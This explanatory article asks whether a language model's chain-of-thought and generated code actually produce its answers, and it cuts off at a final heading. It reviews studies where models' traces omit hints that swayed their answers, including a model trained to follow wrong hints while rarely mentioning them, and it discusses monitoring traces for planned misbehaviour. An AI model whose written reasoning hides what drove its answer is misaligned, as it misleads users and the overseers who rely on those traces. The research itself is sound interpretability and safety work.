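# Whether chain-of-thought and generated code reflect the computation a model performs

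## How a model comes to write reasoning and code before its answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can answer a question immediately, but in the early 2020s researchers found that models often answer mathematical, logical and programming questions better when they write something else first. A *trace* is any text that a model writes before its final answer. It can be reasoning in ordinary language, computer code, or a structure, such as a table, that the model fills in.

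A trace looks like a record of how the model reached the answer, and sometimes it is a fair one. At other times the model would have answered the same without it, or the trace contains a program that no computer ever ran. Suppose someone asks a model how many integers from 1 to 200 are divisible by exactly one of 3 and 5. The model writes one line of Python, a common programming language, and then the answer, 80:

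```python
sum((n % 3 == 0) != (n % 5 == 0) for n in range(1, 201))
```

The line goes through the integers from 1 to 200 (a Python range stops one short of its upper limit). For each integer, it checks whether division by 3 leaves no remainder, then does the same for 5. `!=` means "differs from", so the comparison is true when exactly one check succeeds, and `sum` counts those cases. The line and the answer are both correct, but that doesn't show that the line produced the answer. The reason lies in how a model generates text.

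### One token at a time

Before a language model processes text, software called a tokeniser cuts the text into *tokens*, short chunks such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each number into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer. In each transformer layer, an operation called attention brings information to each position in the text from the positions before it, and a second operation then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vectors that the layers produce are the model's internal *activations*. The model uses the final layer's activations at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. One run through all the layers is a *forward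 pass*.

Each forward pass adds one token to the text. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, divides the process into five operations: tokenise, run the forward pass, select, append, render. Selecting means using the scores to choose a token, either by always taking the highest-scoring one (greedy decoding) or by a weighted random draw. The software appends the chosen token to the sequence, and the next forward pass takes the longer sequence as its input. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. Rendering turns tokens back into readable characters and serves only people, since later passes work from the tokens.

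The cycle is the same for a word of reasoning, a bracket in a line of Python and the final number. When the model writes 80, its input includes the question and the whole line of code. The line can therefore influence the answer, but this doesn't show that it does.

### What a written step can carry

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) made early use of this feedback. They trained models to write the steps of a calculation in a "scratchpad" before the answer. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 and 7 give 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 give 8, and then the answer, 86. Once the carry is written as a token, the model no longer has to hold it in activations, because a later pass can retrieve it through attention. Longer working also gets more computation, since every extra token adds a forward pass. Nye and colleagues also expected that writing digits,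 which have definite values, would keep small errors from building up.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the mechanism in one line. Let S₀ be the user's input, and let M stand for one forward pass together with the choice of a token. Then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means "append". The next step receives Sₖ and nothing else. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add a single word to the board before each reset. Such a person would write down intermediate results. They would also do some of the work in their head within the ten seconds and write only what came of it, perhaps in abbreviations that a visitor would misread.

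The whiteboard analogy is slightly too strict. At each pass, attention lets the newest position draw on the activations for every earlier position. The model either recomputes these or fetches them from a store called the key-value cache, which holds only what could be regenerated from the tokens. So work that the model did on the words of the question remains available many tokens later, even though no written word records it. However, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a result in a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. This limits how many dependent steps a model can take without writing.

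A written result may explain very little about a model's computation, even when the model uses it. Levy and colleagues give the example of the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which a fixed formula gives each number from all the earlier ones. A program that appends one number at a time needs the first five to compute 42, but the list does not contain the formula, and different methods of calculation would produce the same list. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it uses one. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would work just as well for the program but mislead anyone who took it at face value.

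How closely real models resemble that second program is debatable. Korbak and colleagues think that training on human text gives a model a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do, which would make private codes the exception. But this tendency doesn't stop a model from leaving steps out of its written reasoning.

A model may also write a step and then not use it, which Boman lists among the limits of chain-of-thought. Attention makes earlier tokens available, and training determines how much weight they get. If the activations over the question already contain what the answer requires, the model can answer from those without using the line of Python. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish tasks on which a model has to write out its working from tasks on which it only tends to. A count up to 200 is small enough that a capable model may not need the text.

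### From worked examples to reasoning models

The scratchpads of 2021 followed the steps of an algorithm in a fixed format. The looser form now in general use goes back to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Wei and colleagues changed only the prompt, the text a user gives the model, by putting a few worked examples before the question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The solution shows that 2 cans make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, then gives the answer. When the next question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, the model writes 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9. A *chain-of-thought* is a trace like this, with step-by-step reasoning in ordinary language. Wei and colleagues recommended it as an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour, useful for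 finding where the reasoning went wrong, but conceded in the same sentence that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which introduced the *reasoning model*, a model trained to write a long chain-of-thought before it answers, without being prompted to. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training method. The model receives a question, generates a trace, and ends with an answer between special markers. A separate program checks the answer. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what each layer does, so that outputs ending in correct answers become more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward.

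In most such training, the reward depends on the answer, not on whether the steps are sound. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with rewards for an accurate answer and the right format, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A faulty argument that ends in the right number therefore gets the same reward as a valid one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek added sample traces in a conversational style and trained the model to keep to one language. R1's traces are thus readable partly because its developers trained for readability separately from correct answers.

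Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this way of training. Korbak and colleagues argue that because the reward is not based directly on the trace, the trace is under less pressure to look good than the final output is, and may contain things that would not appear in the output, including an intention to misbehave. Kambhampati and colleagues see no reason why text that only has to lead to a rewarded answer should mean what it appears to mean, and they think any sense a person finds in it may be accidental. The training method alone cannot settle this, because it permits meaningful traces but does not require them.

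Users often do not see the raw trace. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold it. OpenAI's documentation, *Reasoning models*, explains that the hidden tokens still take up room in the model's context window, the stretch of text that a forward pass can take as input. Some products display a summary instead. Kambhampati and colleagues rightly distinguish this summary from the trace, since it is written afterward and plays no part in producing the answer. So the line of Python that a user sees may be a small part of what the model wrote before its answer of 80.

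### Code and the software that runs it

Running the Python that a model writes takes an *interpreter*, a program outside the model that carries out the code and returns its real output. The model reaches an interpreter through a *tool call*, which is output in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs. *How tool use works*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for developers, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer lists the available tools along with the question. The model generates a tool call and stops. Other software, either the developer's application or Anthropic's servers, performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues. The result is the only text after the question that the model did not generate.

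When a tool actually runs a model's code, it leaves a record. In OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, which runs Python on an isolated virtual machine, the record is an item labelled `code_interpreter_call` in the data returned to the developer. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* returns what the program printed, any error messages, and a return code that is 0 if the run succeeded. A person reading the finished reply in a chat window may not see any of these records.

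A model with access to an interpreter does not always use it. According to Anthropic's documentation, its model Claude runs code for calculations with large numbers or many steps, and answers simple arithmetic and well-known mathematical facts directly. The count from 1 to 200 looks like a borderline request, and for those the documentation advises users to explicitly ask Claude to run code.

When a model uses tools, its context interleaves chain-of-thought, tool calls and tool results. Kambhampati and colleagues object that the literature lumps these together as "thinking traces". The distinction matters particularly for code, because a line of Python in a tool call must be valid and is executed exactly as written, while the same line in ordinary text can only affect later forward passes.

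### Where the 80 could come from

A reader who sees only the line of Python and the number 80 can't tell whether an interpreter ran the line. If one did, the model put the code in a tool call, Python checked all 200 integers, and the model copied the output.

The model may instead have traced the loop itself, in text. It would write that 3 qualifies and brings the count to 1, that 5 brings it to 2 and 6 to 3, that 9, 10 and 12 bring it to 6, that 15 passes both checks and adds nothing, and so on up to 200. Nye and colleagues trained models to trace Python programs in a similar format, writing each line in the order of execution, followed by the values of the variables at that point. They compared this with direct prediction, in which the model must give a program's output without intermediate steps. If the trace is hidden, the user sees no sign of the loop.

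A quicker method avoids the loop. There are 66 multiples of 3 up to 200, 40 multiples of 5, and 13 multiples of 15. The multiples of 15 are in both of the other groups and should count in neither, so the answer is 66 + 40 − 2 × 13 = 80. The model could write this calculation in its trace or do it in its activations before answering. The Python would then state the problem correctly, but the model would have reached its answer by a different calculation.

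The model may also have calculated nothing. Exercises of this type are common, and the training text may have included this one with its solution. Or the model may have guessed. Six of every 15 consecutive integers qualify, or two fifths, and two fifths of 200 is exactly 80, so even a rough estimate would give the right answer.

The visible code is identical in all these cases. A written trace, whether reasoning or code, is *load-bearing* if the answer causally depends on what it contains. Whether a trace is load-bearing largely determines what a reader can infer from it about the computation that produced the answer.

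People have practical reasons for reading traces as evidence. A programmer who gets 79 will look for a mistake in the line of code, such as a range that stops at 199, but fixing it helps only if that line produced the number. Users who cannot check an answer may trust it because the steps look sound. Developers can use automated monitors to check chains-of-thought for signs of planned misbehaviour, which Korbak and colleagues recommend alongside other safety measures.

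## What it means for an answer to depend on a written trace

To find out whether the model used the line of Python to reach 80, someone has to change the line and see whether the answer changes.

Suppose a researcher stops the model just after it has written the line, changes `range(1, 201)` to `range(1, 231)`, and lets the model continue. The question is still about the integers up to 200, but the edited line covers the integers up to 230. These include 76 multiples of 3, 46 of 5 and 15 of both, so the line now implies 76 + 46 − 2 × 15 = 92. The model will give 92 if it takes its answer from the line, and will still give 80 if it works from the question.

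Let X be the input, M the trace, and Y(X, M) the answer the model gives after X and M. A researcher holds X fixed and replaces M with M*, an altered trace that implies a different answer. The answer depends on the trace if Y(X, M*) is the answer that M* implies.

The question, X, has to stay fixed because it can affect the answer, Y, by two routes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes the route through the trace, X → M → Y, from the direct route, X → Y. If the researcher changed 200 to 230 in the question as well as the trace, both routes would lead to 92, and the researcher could not tell which one the model had used.

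A changed answer doesn't by itself show that the model followed the edit. An answer of 83, for example, would show only that the edit disturbed the model. A model that still answers 80 may have processed the edited line, detected that it no longer fits the question, and corrected for it. A *known-target edit* is an edit like this one, for which a researcher can work out the new answer in advance.

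Most models choose tokens partly at random, so a single run is weak evidence. A researcher who repeats the test might get 92 in 70 of 100 runs and 80 in the other 30. The answer may also depend on some parts of a trace more than others. Replacing `!=` with `or` would make the code count the 93 integers up to 200 that are divisible by at least one of 3 and 5, and a model might follow that edit but not the other. Dependence is therefore a matter of degree. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for judging explanations of models in general by degree. They expected every method of explanation to fail on some input, so a yes-or-no verdict would always be no.

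### Content, presence and need

The definition above is about the content of a trace, but a trace can also help regardless of its content, because it adds forward passes. The table shows how three imaginary models would answer the question about 200 with different text between the question and the answer.

| Text before the answer | Model that uses only the content | Model that uses only the extra tokens | Model that uses neither |
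|---|---|---|---|
| The original line | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| The line edited to 230 | 92 | 80 | 80 |
| A row of dots | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Nothing | 80 | 80 less often | 80 |

The first model follows a program if there is one and otherwise works from the question. Its answer depends on the content of the trace, although it could have answered without a trace.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports a real case of the second pattern. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B to answer two questions in one reply, with separate reasoning for each, and penalised it for putting anything about the second question into the reasoning for the first. The model reached 96.5% accuracy on the second question. Deleting the first block of reasoning lowered this to 94.4%, and putting a single random token in its place restored it completely. The model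 relied on some text being there, regardless of its content, but only for a small share of questions.

A model needs a written trace for a type of problem if it can't solve such problems without writing something first. Models often don't need one. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, which reviews over 100 papers and tests 14 models, reports that on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, models were almost as accurate without a chain-of-thought, except where the question or the response contained an equals sign.

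A type of problem can require a trace even when a particular answer did not depend on one. For example, a model may be unable to multiply two large numbers without writing out the working. If the prompt contains the product, though, the model can copy it and still write out working that has no effect on the answer. Without such a source, needing a trace does imply one of the other two kinds of dependence, because if the model fails when the trace is removed, either the words or the extra tokens were helping.

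### What models do with dots

To separate the effect of a trace's presence from the effect of its content, researchers use *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots. The filler is the same for every question, so it contains no information about any of them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of short strings of digits, and the model has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. With lists of twelve three-digit strings, the model scored 66%, close to chance, when it had to answer immediately, and 100% when dots came first.

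The dots help because each one gives the model another position to compute at. At each dot, the model can add a pair of strings in one layer and check in the next whether a third string completes the sum. It can handle different pairs at different dots at the same time. All the intermediate work is then in the activations, while the text shows only dots.

The model did not easily learn to use the dots. Half of its training examples spelled out the sums of pairs in a form that dots could replace, and models trained only on dots did no better than models without them. Pfau and colleagues noted that the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had gained nothing from filler in earlier tests, but warned against extrapolating this result to larger models.

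In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them, and 51% when the prompt counted from 1 to 300 before the answer. Dummy Latin text and repeats of the problem worked as well as counting. Counting to 3,000 helped no more than counting to 300, but the same model solved 91% when given 12,000 tokens to reason in. On these problems, then, most of the benefit of a trace came from what the model wrote in it.

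Filler does not help every model or every task. Baherwani and colleagues inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 before thirteen models' answers. On four-digit multiplication, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 72% to 82% and DeepSeek V3.2 from 71% to 78%, but Qwen3-235B did not improve and GPT-5.2 fell by two points. Greenblatt saw no significant gain for DeepSeek V3 on arithmetic expressions, but Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%.

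It is only partly clear why filler helps. Brauer and colleagues copied the stored values at the dots from one run into another run whose equations had the same form but a different intermediate value. The answer changed in 35% of cases, and in 6% it became the first run's answer. So the model did at least some of its work on those equations at the dots. But Baherwani and colleagues found a multiplication test on which filler still helped after they blocked it from using any information from the question, so that gain cannot have come from extra work on the problem. Filler can also do harm. With lists of animals or colours as filler, one model's multiplication score fell from about 90% to almost zero because the model stopped answering in the required format.

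When a model does better with a chain-of-thought than without one, the improvement may therefore come from the meaning of the words, or the model may be using only their positions, as it does with dots. The only way to tell which is to change the words.

### Correct, plausible and self-consistent traces

After the edit to 230, the answer 92 depends on the trace but is wrong, because the question still asks about 200. The original line and the answer 80 may both be correct even if the answer doesn't depend on the line. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to dependence. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) estimated, for every step in a trace, how far the model relied on earlier text that the step did not logically require. On mathematical and multi-hop questions (those that chain several facts together), this hidden reliance had only weak or inconsistent links to whether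 the answer was right, but it was associated with greater uncertainty in the model's choice of answer.

We also learn little about whether an answer depends on a trace by asking whether the trace is convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They argue that human judgement can only measure plausibility, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Even useful explanations can be unfaithful. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because they would trust answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlighted words had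 nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

A trace and an answer are *self-consistent* if the trace implies that answer. Anyone can check this by running the line of Python, which gives 80. Jia and colleagues define a related property, *sufficiency*, which holds when H(Y | M), the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the trace is known, is low. They measure it by giving the trace to a separate model and seeing how confidently that model predicts the answer. They point out that this shows the trace contains enough information to determine the answer, but not that the original model used it. To test for use, they define *necessity*, which requires the answer to change when someone alters the trace. (In the terms used here, that is dependence, not need.) No one can establish necessity from a transcript alone.

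### Hints that a trace leaves out

A load-bearing trace may still omit something that influenced the answer. A trace that omits nothing of this kind is *complete*. Most of the evidence on completeness comes from an experimental design that Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. They planted a cue to the answer in the prompt, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, these cues systematically shifted the models' answers, and the chains-of-thought never mentioned them.

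In 2025 Anthropic applied the design to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some prompts contained a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others included invented metadata containing the answer, or told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could now see the answer. The researchers first established that the models were using the hints, then checked whether the traces mentioned them. On average Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. The traces that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

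Anthropic trained a model in settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of its traces.

The percentages depend heavily on the model, on which text researchers check, and on how they classify it. Young ran the same six types of hint on twelve open-weight reasoning models, and the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but in only about 28.6% of the answers that followed. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

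Anthropic noted a further limitation, which was that the questions were not hard enough to require a trace. A model that could answer without writing anything had little need to mention the hint.

### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

Many researchers, including Anthropic's, call a trace unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A transformer computes many things in parallel, and a chain-of-thought is a single line of sentences, so it has to leave out most of the computation. They argue that leaving something out does not make the rest of the trace false.

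They first repeated the hint test on three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, and at least 80% of the traces failed it. They then tested the failed traces in other ways. In one test, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. For one Llama model with the professor hint, it changed in roughly 20–40% of cases, and for the other models mostly in less than 20%. In another test, they adjusted the model's parameters to make it "unlearn" one step of the trace. For the same Llama model, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. The model answers without any trace in this test, so the result shows that it relies on the knowledge in the step, which it could do without writing the step down.

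Their third measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled traces mentions the hint. If n traces follow the hint and c of them mention it, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. For Gemma with the professor hint, the score rose to almost 0.9 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that many omissions are due to limited space. That is a generous reading. Unless no trace at all mentions the hint, the score has to rise with k, and a model that mentions it in just 13% of its traces would reach 0.89 at k = 16. A user normally sees one trace, not sixteen. With the metadata hint, and with one that marked the suggested option with black squares, the score hardly rose at all.

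Their best evidence comes from mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a hint between the two routes from input to answer. Let X_h be the question with the hint added, M_h the trace that the model wrote after seeing it, and p(X, M) the probability of the hinted answer given an input and a trace. Averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(X_h, M) − p(X, M)

indirect effect = p(X, M_h) − p(X, M)

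The direct effect measures how the answer changes when the hint is added but the original trace is kept. The indirect effect measures how the answer changes when the hint is left out but the original trace is replaced with the one the model wrote under the hint's influence, so it tests whether the answer depends on the trace. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and dataset, although none of these traces mentioned the hint. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for the metadata hint, which simply states the answer, while the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares hint.

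These results show that a trace can carry a hint's influence even when it omits the hint. That influence may not come through the reasoning in the trace, because some traces state an answer before they end, and a model that receives such a trace may just copy that answer.

Different tests of dependence can also disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that all of them are proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jia and colleagues found such a disagreement when they compared two reasoning models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. The first model mentioned the hint in 89.4% of cases and the second in 54.3%. The first depended more on its trace by a measure based on gradients (how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token), and less by a measure that hides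 the trace from the answer. Jia and colleagues conclude that the second measure is biased. But a model that mentions hints more often does not necessarily rely more on its trace, so bias in the measure may not fully explain the disagreement.

One account of how a hint can act through a trace that never mentions it is that the hint slightly shifts many small choices in the reasoning, such as which fact to bring up, how to phrase it, and whether to raise an objection. A hint towards option C might raise the chance of a sentence in favour of C from one in five to one in four each time. None of these sentences would look odd, but their effects would add up over a long trace. In experiments that support this account, researchers copied the opening sentences of hinted traces into the same questions without the hint and let a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 continue. In general, the more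 sentences they copied, the more often the model ended on the hinted answer. Zaman and Srivastava also found signs of the hint inside the model. When they translated intermediate activations into the nearest words, terms such as "professor" appeared near "however" and at the start of numbered steps, even though the traces contained no such terms.

A trace influenced by a hint can still pass a formal test of completeness. Jia and colleagues call a trace complete if I(X; Y | M) ≈ 0, meaning that the input X gives almost no further information about the answer Y to someone who knows the trace M. If a hint affects the answer only through the sentences it encourages in the trace, the trace meets this condition even if it never mentions the hint. Someone who checks the steps will find the argument that led to the answer, but not why the model argued for that option.

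Nudging does not explain every omission. In one of Anthropic's examples, the reasoning in the trace supports the correct answer, but the trace then switches to the hinted one without explanation, so the reasoning plainly did not lead to the final answer. The hint test counts this trace and a nudged one as the same failure. Telling them apart requires swapping traces while keeping the question fixed.

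## Code that an interpreter runs, and what running it guarantees

An experiment is needed to find out whether a model's answer depends on the words in a prose trace. Code seems to make that experiment unnecessary. If an interpreter runs the line that counts integers up to 200, and the user receives whatever Python prints, then the line produced the 80. If the line had counted integers up to 230, the user would have received 92.

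Several groups built systems on this idea in 2022 and 2023. *PAL* (program-aided language models; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gave a model worked examples whose solutions were short programs. In the example about Roger's tennis balls, the program sets `tennis_balls = 5` and `bought_balls = 2 * 3` and adds the two. The example ends with the code and doesn't state the answer, 11, so the model also stops after the code when it gets a new question. Ordinary software then runs the program in Python, and the result is the answer.

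PAL helped most where the arithmetic was hard. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the code-writing model Codex solved 65.6% with chain-of-thought and 72.0% with PAL. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 23.1% with chain-of-thought, but only to 61.2% with PAL. In 16 of 25 cases compared, the model wrote nearly the same reasoning for the small and the large numbers, so the calculation was the main thing that failed. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) divided the work the same way and gained about 12% on average over chain-of-thought on eight sets of mathematical and financial questions.

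*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) aimed for faithfulness as well as accuracy. In its method, the model translates a question into a chain that mixes prose with a formal language such as Python. A deterministic solver, which always returns the same output for the same input, then executes the chain to get the answer, so the answer depends on the formal steps. *Logic-LM* (2023), which applies the idea to logic problems, guarantees faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Even when a program misstates the question, the answer still depends on that program.

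Only the part that Python executes has this guarantee. When PAL's programs include prose steps, the model writes them as comments, which Python skips. Changing a comment to contradict the code below it would not change the answer. Comments may still affect what code the model writes, because it generates each line from the text before it. Variable names may do the same. Gao and colleagues found that meaningful names were critical to PAL's results, although Python would compute the same value if every variable were consistently renamed.

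### What the guarantee assumes

The argument has three premises: an interpreter ran the code in the trace, its real output came back, and the final answer came from that output. If all three hold, the answer depends on the program by construction, and no one has to test the model to show this. PAL's software enforces all three. Many later systems don't, because they let the model continue writing after the code has run.

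The code that runs sometimes differs slightly from the code in the trace. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer questions about images by writing Python that crops or rotates them. Before running the code, the software fixes indentation, loads common libraries and moves crop coordinates that fall outside the image back inside it. If the code still fails, the model receives the error message and can rewrite the code or continue without it. The model may therefore answer after a failed run without using any program's output.

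The output must also come from the interpreter. A model can write an invented result that may look just like a real one in the finished text.

### Running code and simulating it

Switching from chain-of-thought to PAL changes both how the solution is written, in code instead of prose, and where the calculation is done, in Python instead of by the model. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated these two changes by adding an intermediate condition called *simulated execution*, in which the model writes a program and then works out the result itself.

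| Condition | What the model writes | What produces the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Reasoning, with code forbidden | The model | 17.21% |
| Simulated code | A Python program, then reasoning about what it does | The model | 17.37% |
| Executed code | The same program | Python | 48.84% |

The test had 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, graph algorithms and optimisation. Six models attempted each problem three times. Codestral and Mixtral 8x22B are open models, and GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash are closed. Moving from prose to simulated code changed accuracy by 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.61. Running the same programs in Python added 31.47 points. On these tasks, almost all of the advantage of code came from running it.

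Because simulation and execution share their programs, Tong and colleagues could break the gap down. Let C be the event that the program's real output is correct. Let e be the chance that the model's simulation gives a wrong answer when C holds, and r the chance that it gives the right answer when C does not hold. Then

accuracy when executed − accuracy when simulated = P(C) · e − P(not C) · r

In 33.08% of all cases, the program was correct but the model's own working led to a wrong answer, which is the term P(C) · e. The model reached the right answer despite a faulty program in 1.61% of cases, which is P(not C) · r. Since 48.84% of the programs were correct, the models got wrong answers from about two thirds of the correct programs (33.08 / 48.84) and right answers from about 3% of the faulty ones. Tong and colleagues treat 1.61% as an upper limit on how often a model's working corrects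 for a faulty program, since a model may ignore its program and answer from the question.

That possibility affects the whole simulated condition. A model that follows its program but makes many mistakes could score about the same as it does in prose, and so could a model that writes a program and then solves the problem as it would have without one. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases. This problem doesn't arise with executed code, because the software takes the answer from Python.

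The gap was widest on six tasks that are NP-hard, meaning that no one knows a method that solves every case quickly. On these, the models scored 16.8% when they simulated their code and 69.7% when Python ran it. The Python environment included PuLP, a library for optimisation problems, so a program could describe a problem and solve it with a single library call. Such a program does cause the answer, but the trace doesn't include the steps the library uses to find it.

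The results for stronger models are harder to interpret. On a subset of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.57% with prose, 41.43% with simulated code and 54.01% with executed code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.73%, 73.42% and 77.54%, but these percentages are based on 330, 158 and 138 problems respectively. Opus solved 174 problems with prose, 116 with simulated code and 107 with executed code, so prose scores highest if the missing problems count as failures.

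### When the model has the last word

Gao and colleagues ran each program once, at the end, but noted that one could also run it piece by piece and feed the results back to the model. Tool-using models now commonly work this way. *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model and Python alternate for up to ten rounds, and the model, not the interpreter, gives the final answer.

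In such a loop, code may only check an answer the model already has. In one of their examples, the model has to write four sentences that end in given words. It drafts them, runs a check that finds a mistake, and corrects the draft. The final text depends on the code here, since the draft would probably have stood if the check had reported no error. If the first draft had been right, the same check would not have changed the answer.

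A model may also receive a correct result and answer something else. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, give an example with the curve y = ½x² − 9. The question asks for the square of the smallest distance between the curve and the origin. With u = x², the squared distance is

u + (u/2 − 9)² = u²/4 − 8u + 81

which is smallest at u = 16, where it equals 17. The model's code returned 17. Its own reasoning had led to 18, and it answered 18.

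Xu and colleagues call this failure "Tool Ignored". They used a language model to classify more than 32,000 cases from open models that combine reasoning with Python. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers involved a conflict between the model's reasoning and the tool's output, and in more than half of these conflicts the model followed its reasoning. For each of four models on each of four datasets, at least 15% of the errors were cases in which the tool's output was correct and the model overrode it. These are shares of wrong answers, so they don't show how often models ignore tools in general. Overriding a tool can also be right, because the program may be faulty.

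To reduce the problem without retraining, they estimated how confident a model was in its code. At each of the n tokens in a block of code, they took the probability of the model's most likely token, pᵢ, and computed the geometric mean:

confidence = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

If the confidence reached a threshold, they inserted an instruction to accept the tool's result, and otherwise one to reconsider. Across eight models, average accuracy on five mathematical benchmarks rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points. Some of the gain may come from the reconsidering, but it suggests that the models often had a correct result in their context and needed a prompt to use it.

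### Corrupting what a tool returns

Changing a tool's output is a more direct way to test whether a model uses it. Hou and colleagues did this with images, after a simpler check on two earlier models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, which crop large images to find small objects. For each question a model had answered correctly, they asked GPT-4o whether any of the crops showed an object the question was about. At least one did in 57% of cases for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel-Reasoner. In the rest, the crops showed the wrong part of the image and the model still answered correctly, perhaps because the answer options revealed the answer.

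CodeV was trained with a reward for crops that contain useful evidence, and about 80% of its crops were relevant. But a model can make a relevant crop and not use it. Hou and colleagues therefore ran four tests, each corrupting every image the tools returned in a different way: masking it, replacing it with random noise, replacing it with a crop from elsewhere in the picture, or removing it. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of questions on which each kind of behaviour changed.

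| Model | Reasoning text changed | Later tool use changed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV | 79.2–90.1% | 24.1–50.8% | 8.0–9.6% |
| DeepEyes | 2.6–6.3% | 0.0–0.5% | 4.7–5.8% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 16.8–39.7% | 2.6–18.3% | 1.0–4.2% |

CodeV reacted much more than the other two, but mainly in its intermediate steps. When an image was useless, it often switched to reasoning in text or answered directly. It still had the question and the original picture, and its final answer was usually the same as before.

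Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on tool outputs. The evidence is strong for its reasoning text but weaker for its answers, more than 90% of which stayed the same. The test is also not a known-target edit, because random noise doesn't imply any particular answer. An unchanged answer could mean that the model had never used the crop, or that it had used it but reached the same answer another way when the crop was useless. A sharper test would return a crop in which the object has a different colour and check whether the model reports that colour.

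### Answers that appear in the output

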